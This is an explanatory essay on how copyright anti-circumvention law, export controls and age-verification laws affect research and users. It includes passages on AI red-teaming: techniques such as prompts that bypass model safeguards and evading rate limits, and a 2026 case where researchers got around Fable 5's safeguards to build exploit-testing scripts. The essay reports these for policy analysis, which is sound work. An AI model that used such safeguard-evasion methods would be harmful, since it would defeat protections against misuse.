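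The next case put members of the public at risk. In 2005 Sony BMG was selling music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. To hide itself, the software concealed any file whose name began with certain characters, and virus writers soon used it to hide their own files. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, exposed it on 31 October. Felten and his student Alex Halderman told the Copyright Office that they had known about it about a month earlier but had held back while they consulted lawyers about section 1201. A company had already threatened to sue Halderman two years before, for pointing out that customers could defeat its CD protection by holding down the shift key, though it backed down almost at once.

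This is the clearest documented case of harm from the law's effect on research, because the date of someone else's publication shows how long the delay lasted. The evidence that the law caused the delay is still the researchers' own account of why they waited, and the delay of a month was a small part of the period in which Sony sold the discs.

### Printers and garage doors

Some manufacturers used section 1201 against competitors who had copied nothing of value. Lexmark sued Static Control Components for selling a chip that let cheap refilled cartridges work in Lexmark printers. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued Skylink over a universal remote control. Both plaintiffs argued that the rival product bypassed a lock on the software in their machines.

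Lexmark and Chamberlain both lost on appeal in 2004. The Sixth Circuit noted that anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its main program from the printer's memory, and compared Lexmark's lock to one on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. The Federal Circuit went further in Chamberlain's case, holding that a plaintiff must show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Otherwise, it reasoned, any manufacturer could add a fragment of locked software to a product and use the law to block competing accessories.

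In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in a case about Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its user was away. The court found that Glider's users did not infringe copyright when they broke the game's rules, but that its seller still violated section 1201 by evading the software that detected such programs. In the western states, where most large technology companies have their headquarters, a company can therefore violate section 1201 even if no one infringes copyright.

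The printer ruling did not settle the matter even for printers. Michael Weinberg, a law and policy specialist at New York University, has asked for renewal of an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers break locks to use other companies' printing materials. Weinberg reports in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* that nobody opposed the request this time, and the Copyright Office announced in October that it intends to renew the exemption. Disputes over accessories have largely moved from the courts to this exemption process, in which someone has to file for renewal every three years.

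### The repair for security research

The Sony affair led to an exemption in 2006, but only for locks on music CDs that created security flaws. A broader exemption came in 2015, and Felten and Halderman were among the academics who petitioned for it.

| Rule | Research that the exemption covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Music CDs whose locks create security flaws | Expired in 2010 |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers | Expired in 2012 |
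| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, cars, some implanted medical devices | Mostly delayed by a year; controlled environment; no breach of any other law |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or another computer with its owner's permission | No breach of any other law |
| 2021 | As in 2018 | Other laws still apply, but breaking one no longer cancels the exemption |

Until the rules changed in 2021, a researcher who broke an unrelated law while testing a device also lost her exemption from section 1201, so one mistake could create two liabilities. To be confident of the exemption, she needed a lawyer to check her plans against every other law that might apply. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) welcomed the change but objected that distributing circumvention tools was still illegal.

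Suppliers of those tools risk being sued. Corellium sells virtual copies of the iPhone, which researchers use to look for flaws. Apple sued it in 2019 for infringing copyright and violating section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. In December 2020 a federal judge in Florida held that Corellium's copying was fair use but let the section 1201 claim proceed toward trial, and the companies settled the following year. The security firm Bishop Fox has warned that the ban exposes independent suppliers to private lawsuits and criminal penalties, even though good-faith research often depends on their products.

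### Computer-crime charges

Researchers also had to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A researcher who breaks the digital lock on her own thermostat mainly risks violating section 1201. If she tests the manufacturer's server, the 1986 Act applies because the server is somebody else's computer. Congress did not define "without authorization", and prosecutors at times argued that it covered merely breaking a website's terms of use.

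The courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that academics who planned to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Act by violating the sites' terms. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with permission to use a database does not break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose.

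In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases where the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Under its definition, taken from the Copyright Office's exemption, a person must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. The department added that calling something research does not protect a person who finds flaws to extort money from the owner.

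The policy dealt with the prosecutions that researchers feared most. But it is easy to withdraw, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the 1986 Act if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. It also covers only security research, so it does not protect somebody who tests a system for racial bias.

### What the Copyright Office decided about AI

That limit became important when researchers began to test AI models for faults unrelated to hacking. In the 2024 round, supporters asked for an exemption for good-faith research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, described this research as "not limited to security or safety" in its *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The proposal covered tests for discrimination and for sexually explicit or infringing output. Academic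 researchers supported it, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the Register. The Justice Department also wrote in favour of protecting such research. The opponents at the April hearing included AACS, which licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024).

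The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Register's recommendation. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). She suggested Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision concerned the reach of section 1201 and was not a judgment on the research (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

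Suppose a tester uses a chatbot to check whether it gives worse career advice to women. The company notices hundreds of odd questions and closes her account. She hasn't broken a digital lock, so an exemption from section 1201 would not get her account back.

The refusal therefore helped testers in one way. The Office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to common techniques such as writing prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how many requests a user may send. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called this good news for red teamers, in an analysis co-written by Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption as the council's coordinator. A tester threatened under section 1201 for using these techniques can now cite the Office's conclusion, which would probably carry weight with a judge but does not bind one. It offers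 no protection against claims under other laws or for breach of contract.

The remaining gap concerns models behind real locks. Many products, such as phones and cars, can run AI models on the device, and manufacturers may encrypt them. A researcher who decrypts a car's pedestrian-detection model to see whether an attacker could make it miss pedestrians is doing security research, so the exemption covers her. If she decrypts the same file to see whether the model misses dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, she is probably breaking the law. Both tests pose the same very small risk to the manufacturer's copyright.

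Companies can close part of the gap themselves, because breaking a lock with the copyright owner's permission is not circumvention. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The promise protects only research on the systems of companies that adopt it, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to do so. British ministers, by contrast, will be able to authorise people to test AI systems for abuse images whether or not the developer agrees.

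The next round is under way, and four petitions ask the Office to renew the security research exemption. One is from the cryptographers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who also petitioned in 2015. Nobody had objected as of September, according to the weekly bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026). In October the Office announced that it intends to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and must go through the full procedure. It has grouped that request and the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Renewal does not extend the security exemption to tests for bias. After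 this round, the next chance to extend it will come in 2030, by which time developers will have replaced today's models many times.

### Locks against AI companies

Copyright owners and websites have also begun using section 1201 against companies that collect text, pictures and music to train or run AI. These companies often argue that such copying is fair use. A claim under section 1201 lets a plaintiff avoid that argument, because the claim concerns how the company obtained the copies. In September 2025 the large record companies added such a claim to their suit against Suno, an AI music generator, alleging that it had broken YouTube's protection to extract songs.

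A month later Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that collect web data. It alleged that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's results pages by evading SearchGuard, Google's system for telling people from automated programs. Reddit did not own SearchGuard, and its users hold the copyright in most of what they write. It sued as a company injured by the circumvention, which section 1201 allows. Google sued one of the three firms, SerpApi, in December.

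SearchGuard raises the same question as the printer case, because anyone with a browser can read the pages it protects from robots. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a circumvention claim against OpenAI by the publisher Ziff Davis. The publisher had relied on robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. The judge likened the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which does not control access to the lawn. Systems that block automated visitors are closer to a lock. Damages accumulate with each act of circumvention, so if a court counted every page request separately, a million requests would cost at least $200 million.

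Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Felten, argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (2026) that such claims also endanger researchers and journalists, who rely on automated tools to make sense of what people post online. His legal point is reasonable, since section 1201 contains no general exception for journalism. However, the defendants in the Reddit, Google and Suno cases are commercial firms, so the harm to researchers is still a prediction. Universities already have some protection under a 2021 exemption that lets their researchers break the locks on films and e-books to build collections for computer analysis, provided that they obtained the works legally and store them securely (Authors Alliance, *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

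### What supporters credit to the law

The film, music and games industries say they could not offer their work online without legal protection for their locks. There is some evidence that the locks themselves can work. William Volckmann studied 86 computer games that used a lock called Denuvo and estimated that a game lost about a fifth of its revenue if pirates broke the lock in the first week after release, and almost nothing if it held for twelve weeks. In music, however, Laurina Zhang found that when the big record labels removed locks from downloads between 2007 and 2009, sales of the affected albums rose by about 10 percent, with most of the gain going to less popular albums.

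Neither study measures how much protection section 1201 adds beyond the lock itself. People crack games even though it is illegal. The tool ban probably matters more, because it keeps unlocking software out of ordinary shops and off respectable companies' websites. A customer who would never visit a pirate site might still buy and use a cheap program that could copy any film. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine 2600 from publishing a program that unscrambled DVDs. Copies stayed easy to find elsewhere online, but major American retailers did not openly sell such programs.

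Supporters also point out, correctly, that companies have rarely sued researchers. Felten's critics never took him to court, Halderman's critics dropped their threat, and prosecutors charged Sklyarov over a commercial product. When Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, challenged the law in 2016 because he wanted to publish a book on security flaws, the Justice Department eventually told the court that his book would not violate it. But researchers cannot know in advance that a threat will be dropped, and each withdrawn threat leaves the next researcher without a ruling to rely on.

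### Research that never happened

Nobody can count the projects that researchers abandoned, but the closest evidence is a survey that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration helped to organise in 2016. Of more than 400 security researchers who responded, 60 percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, the question did not separate section 1201 from other laws, and researchers who said they might hold back had not necessarily done so. Still, the result suggests that legal threats can leave flaws unrepaired, because a company cannot repair a flaw that nobody reports to it. However, 92 percent of respondents said they generally coordinated with companies in some way, so fear of legal action had not stopped the practice.

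Casey Ellis said in 2024 that companies had often used the Act to retaliate against researchers, and that this discouraged them from starting work (Alger, 2024). Ellis has a stake in the matter because he founded Bugcrowd, which sells security testing by outside researchers.

Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows how hard it is to determine how much harm the law did in a particular case. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that reduced pollution only during official tests. In July 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption for car software, fearing that owners would alter their engines for more power and increase emissions. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of cheating. Campaigners argued that independent researchers could have found the code years earlier if examining it had been legal. They may be right, but the engineers at West Virginia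 University who uncovered the problem did so by measuring exhaust on the road, without needing the code. Anyone could have tested the cars that way during the six years the fraud lasted, which suggests that lack of attention protected Volkswagen at least as much as section 1201 did.

The staggered exemptions offer one way to better estimate the ban's effect on research. The exemption for consumer devices took effect in October 2016, and the one for industrial equipment followed in October 2018. If the ban had been holding research back, published reports of flaws in consumer devices should have grown faster than reports about industrial equipment in those two years. The comparison would be rough, because more cheap internet-connected gadgets were being sold at the same time, and researchers could find flaws in many of them without breaking any lock.

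## Export controls on encryption and on hacking tools

While Congress was making it illegal to break digital locks, another part of the US government was requiring American companies to use weak encryption in the software they sold abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The aim was to keep foreign governments and criminals from using codes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not break.

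### Keys made to be broken

A cipher's strength depends largely on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many values, too many for anyone to search.

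From 1992 the government quickly approved software for export if it was limited to 40-bit ciphers. It also limited the length of keys in RSA, the method by which a browser and a website agree on a cipher key. The export maximum for RSA was 512 bits, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*. RSA keys are longer because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number instead of guessing.

Export controls on encryption also weakened security inside the United States, although Americans could in theory have kept strong encryption for themselves. A website could be visited by browsers with either strong or weak encryption, so the designers of SSL, the protocol that secures web connections, let the browser and the server pick a method that both supported, and included the weak "export" methods among the options. An American shop that wanted foreign customers had to accept the weak methods. Netscape,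 which made the leading browser, published a strong edition for the United States and a weak international one. To get the strong edition, users had to prove that they were in the country, and most Americans didn't bother.

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, as the government intended, though it recommended relaxing them. But the controls could not stop foreign programmers from writing encryption software. A 1999 George Washington University study found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Foreign buyers therefore had alternatives to American products, but the count doesn't measure how many sales the controls displaced, because some of the foreign companies would have existed anyway. In January 2000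 the government let companies export retail software with keys of any length once the software had been reviewed.

### Three flaws, fifteen years later

Nobody had to remove the weak encryption methods once they were no longer required, and many servers kept offering them. In 2015 and 2016, researchers announced three flaws that depended on these old methods.

| Flaw | Leftover from the export rules | What else had to go wrong | Share of sites with browser-trusted certificates | Share of the million most popular sites |
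|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (March 2015) | 512-bit RSA keys | Browsers accepted a weak key they had not asked for | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam (May 2015) | 512-bit keys for Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key | The protocol let an intruder alter the choice of method unnoticed, and browsers accepted very short keys | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN (March 2016) | 40-bit ciphers in SSL 2, a version from 1995 | Owners left SSL 2 switched on, often on a mail server that shared its key with the website | 22% | 25% |

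The FREAK figures come from *The FREAK Attack*, published by Censys, a service that scans the internet. In all three cases, someone who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, might have been able to read traffic that appeared secure to both ends. Export keys were hard for ordinary criminals to break in the 1990s, but computers later became much faster. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours for as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books. The technology news site LWN reported that the NSA's own website was affected.

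Laws of this kind can therefore hurt the people they were meant to protect long after repeal. Still, nobody has publicly documented a theft that used any of the three flaws. This is weak evidence that none happened, because an eavesdropper would leave little trace. The known damage is exposure and the cost of repairs.

The law was only partly to blame for FREAK. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) traces the weak methods to the government's attempt to restrict strong encryption, without which engineers would have had no reason to design keys that the NSA could break. But vendors had fifteen years to remove the weak methods. The protocol's 2006 version had forbidden them, and software makers kept them for older connections. The browsers' part in FREAK was a programming error. CERT/CC's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK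 attack)* (2015), a notice from a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, describes programs that accepted the short keys "even when not specifically requesting" them. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed at the time that a server's old setting should have been harmless if browsers had refused keys they had not requested.

Removal was also easy for many sites once they had a reason. Censys found that the affected share of servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent after the announcement, though the share among the most popular sites fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

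The POODLE flaw, announced in October 2014, also worked by pushing a connection back to an obsolete version of the protocol, but export rules had nothing to do with it. Vendors keep old code because deleting it might cut off a customer and leaving it in causes them no problems that they notice. They would probably have kept some obsolete code even without the export rules. Because of those rules, the code they kept included support for deliberately breakable keys, and the officials who relaxed the rules in 2000 set no deadline for removing the old modes.

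### A definition that described the defenders' tools

Governments next tried to control exports of hacking tools. After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners showed that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. A human rights campaign then pressed for limits on exports, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that agree on lists of arms and sensitive technology to control, added two kinds of surveillance technology to their list. The entry on equipment for monitoring internet traffic was narrow and caused little trouble, but the entry on "intrusion software" caused a great deal.

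The drafters defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and either to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions from outside. Spyware fits that definition, and so does the harmless demonstration a researcher writes to convince a company that its product has a security flaw. The countries controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself. An email explaining how a flaw works could count as controlled technology.

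Negotiators told the legal website Just Security that they had wanted to control products such as FinFisher, which a British-German group marketed to secret police agencies, without restricting researchers' exploits. The definition reflected little of that intention. It did not mention the buyer or the purpose, though it did exempt software that enforces digital copyright locks.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, published a draft American version of the controls and invited comments for sixty days. The draft proposed a policy of refusing licences for products that could handle zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. BIS received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google wrote that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to continue its ordinary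 security work. Part of the reason was the rule on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country, so an engineer in California might have needed a licence to describe a bug to a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS withdrew the draft and went back to the other countries to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of flaws, joined the American technical team. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording had inadvertently covered the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks, and that the negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive work. In December 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software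 entry from tools for operating intrusion software to tools for commanding it.

The American rule took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows most sales and exchanges without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, most government customers in places such as China and Russia, or exporters who know or have reason to know that somebody will use the product on a system without the owner's permission. The 2013 text had no such condition about the exporter's knowledge. Microsoft still complained that its staff would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government.

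So public comment led to the text being corrected before it could bind any American, but the United States went nearly seven years without a rule. It is less clear that this averted a disaster. The European Union applied the original wording from the end of 2014, and no European researcher is known to have been prosecuted for sharing a flaw. The controls did discourage some legitimate work. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where competitors earn prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers then fix, because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. This harm was much smaller than the commenters had predicted, and European regulators may have limited it by interpreting the entry generously.

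The entry also led to action against some of the companies it was written for. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former executives of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The group had already filed for insolvency after police raids. The spyware trade continued, partly because some of the largest sellers were in Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and decides for itself whom its companies may supply.

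### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law against the AI developer Anthropic. The company had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying system, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was for general sale, while a small group of trusted partners received Mythos for defensive security work. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

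Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. The company over-complied on a very large scale, but it had little choice because it had no time to build a nationality check.

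BIS has long been able to "inform" a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule, and it had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern. The letter was based on a fear that such agencies in China or Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

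Both grounds are open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas the order also covered ordinary foreign civilians, such as a Canadian dentist. A larger difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not export anything. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's computers. BIS itself said in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

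The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and gradually acquires some of its abilities. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the order at least plausible on its face. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an answer containing the information needed to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

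No court settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The company dropped the case once the models were available again. Felten's suit over his watermark paper had also ended without a ruling on the law.

### Was the danger real?

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said this made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was a narrow trick that exposed minor weaknesses.

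Anthropic later published a test of its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. In the single case where Fable had shown how to exploit one, every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result. Moussouris read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and reached a similar view. She said the researchers had asked the models to repair faulty code and then, over several manual steps, turned the repairs into scripts that tested them, which defenders do every day. She was publicly campaigning against the order, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee on information systems and had no evident reason to flatter the company.

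More than 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to relent, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). They argued that the order disarmed defenders while China's models were only months behind, and that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second argument weakens the first, because defenders who could easily switch to an equivalent model did not lose much. Anthropic, however, says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, which gave the government a stronger reason to worry about Mythos than about Fable.

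There is also little evidence of displacement. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, relays the claim that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was filling the gap, but nobody seems to have counted the customers who switched. Moussouris wrote in July that the cutoff had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down, but eighteen days is too short to tell. The best-supported findings are that a very large number of lawful users lost a tool for nearly three weeks, and that the demonstration behind the order gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

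The order did change the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to alter the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If Moussouris is right that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, some of the harm to defenders outlasted the order.

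A less visible effect may be to discourage open reporting of faults. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, as outside testers are supposed to do under safety policy, and the result was the recall of a product their employer had invested in. The next company to find such a flaw has a reason to tell only the developer, or to word its report very mildly. There is no evidence yet that any company has done so. When Anthropic restored Fable, it opened a programme for outsiders to report ways around the model's safeguards.

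### Licensing by letter

The Commerce Department could have published a general rule, as it did in 2015. On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice procedure in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Urgency is a fair reason to skip public comment when a foreign army might be days from using a weapon, but a poor one if weaker models that anyone can buy could do the same thing.

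Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Other developers have good reason to volunteer, because they may be treated as Anthropic was if the government objects to a model they have released. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of the administration, calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

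Some specialists doubt that export law suits published AI models but still see a use for it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic had not published Fable's weights and could switch the model off within hours. This made the order effective in a way that the encryption rules never were, but it also made a mistaken order much more harmful.

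The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not determine in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. By contrast, security researchers in 2015 could tell BIS that its definition described their own work because they could read the definition.

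## Age checks for websites and social media

Anthropic switched its models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. Websites have similar trouble telling which users are children. For years most American sites asked visitors for a date of birth and accepted the answer, but since 2023 lawmakers in the United States, Britain and Australia have demanded stricter checks. Researchers have been unusually quick to measure how people respond, but they know much more about adults than about the children these laws are meant to protect.

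### Thirteen or over

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to give parents control over what websites collect about their children. A site must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, but only if the site is aimed at children or has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. Verifying consent is expensive, since it can involve signed forms, card payments or phone calls. General services such as Facebook therefore set a minimum age of 13, asked for a date of birth and did little to check it. A company that checked more carefully might have found younger users, and would then have had to contact their parents or close their accounts.

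In 2011 the Microsoft researcher danah boyd and three colleagues published *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, a survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 percent said their child had a Facebook account. Of those parents, 82 percent knew about the account when the child signed up, and 76 percent helped the child sign up.

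So a law meant to make companies ask parents for consent led many parents to help their children lie about their age. The survey does not show that children were worse off than they would have been without COPPA, because Facebook might then have admitted ten-year-olds openly and collected the same data. But a false birthday causes later protections that rely on recorded age to miss the child. A girl who joins at ten by claiming to be 13 is recorded as an adult when she is 15. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), asked eight large services about the first half of 2024 and found that many still accepted whatever age a child gave.

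### Pornhub withdraws

Louisiana's law, in force since January 2023, requires a site to check visitors' ages if a substantial share of its content, defined in most states as a third, is pornographic. Sites can ask for a government ID or a credit card, or estimate age from a face, but they can't rely on visitors typing in a birthday. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025, and 25 states had such laws by the end of that November.

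Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in 23 of those states. It checks ages in Louisiana and says that Ohio's law does not apply to it. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and kept operating without age checks. After FOSTA-SESTA, sex-advertising sites had to move abroad to get out of reach of US law, but these two sites were already there.

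Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the effect of state age-verification laws using Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state. They registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick the method that gave the most striking result, and compared states with the laws to a synthetic control built from states without them. Three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51 percent for the largest complying site, up 48.1 percent for the largest non-complying site, and up 23.6 percent for VPNs. A VPN (virtual private network) routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a Texan can appear to be in California.

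The fall and the rise start from different bases, so they do not cancel out. If people in a state had made 100 searches a week for the first site and 50 for the second, they would now make 51 fewer for the first and 24 more for the second. The direction of the changes is more certain than their size. An earlier draft, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, put the rise in VPN searches at 34.2 percent.

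The economist George Ford used the same kind of data in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025), with weekly figures for every state from January 2022 to September 2025. He measured the effect from the week Pornhub closed in a state. VPN searches rose by about 47 percent that week, and the increase faded over roughly twenty weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30 percent and stayed about 25 percent higher.

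Google Trends does not show whether a search for a VPN came from a 15-year-old or a 50-year-old. It also misses visits by regular users who type a site's address directly. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so the decline in VPN searches that Ford found would appear whether people gave up or all succeeded in installing one. A Texan who searches for Pornhub through a VPN may be counted as a Californian, which would exaggerate the fall in Texas searches.

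Ford nevertheless concludes that the laws' costs seem to exceed their benefits. He estimates that adult users of pornography outnumber minors by 25 to one, and calculates that the laws are worthwhile only if the harm of pornography to a minor is at least 20 times the benefit of access to an adult. He seems to have compared the shares of minors and adults who use VPNs instead of the shares who do not, and correcting this raises the figure to nearly 30. A supporter of the laws could accept either figure, since an adult who cannot reach Pornhub has lost one website among many. The calculation also depends on the share of minors the laws deter, which Ford acknowledges nobody has measured.

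### Where 100 hours went

The best American evidence comes from software that people had agreed to install on about 550,000 computers and phones. It recorded which sites they visited whether or not they were using a VPN. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it had not, from 2022 to 2024. They report what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 most popular pornography sites:

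| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Stayed on sites that obeyed it, apparently by VPN | 30 |
| Moved from sites that obeyed to sites that did not | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

People moving to other sites reduced the laws' effect but did not cancel it. Of the 50 hours spent on sites that obeyed, a fifth stopped instead of moving elsewhere. The time that moved went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, although Ford had warned that people would end up on worse sites with no moderation.

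The researchers inferred the VPN figure, because the software did not record whether a VPN was running. They could not see private browsing windows, and 87 percent of the devices were computers, although Pornhub says about 92 percent of its American visits come from phones. The largest gap is that the sample included only adults. Adults may lawfully watch pornography, so the loss of those ten hours of viewing is a drawback of these laws. The benefit would be the hours that children stopped watching, which the study did not measure.

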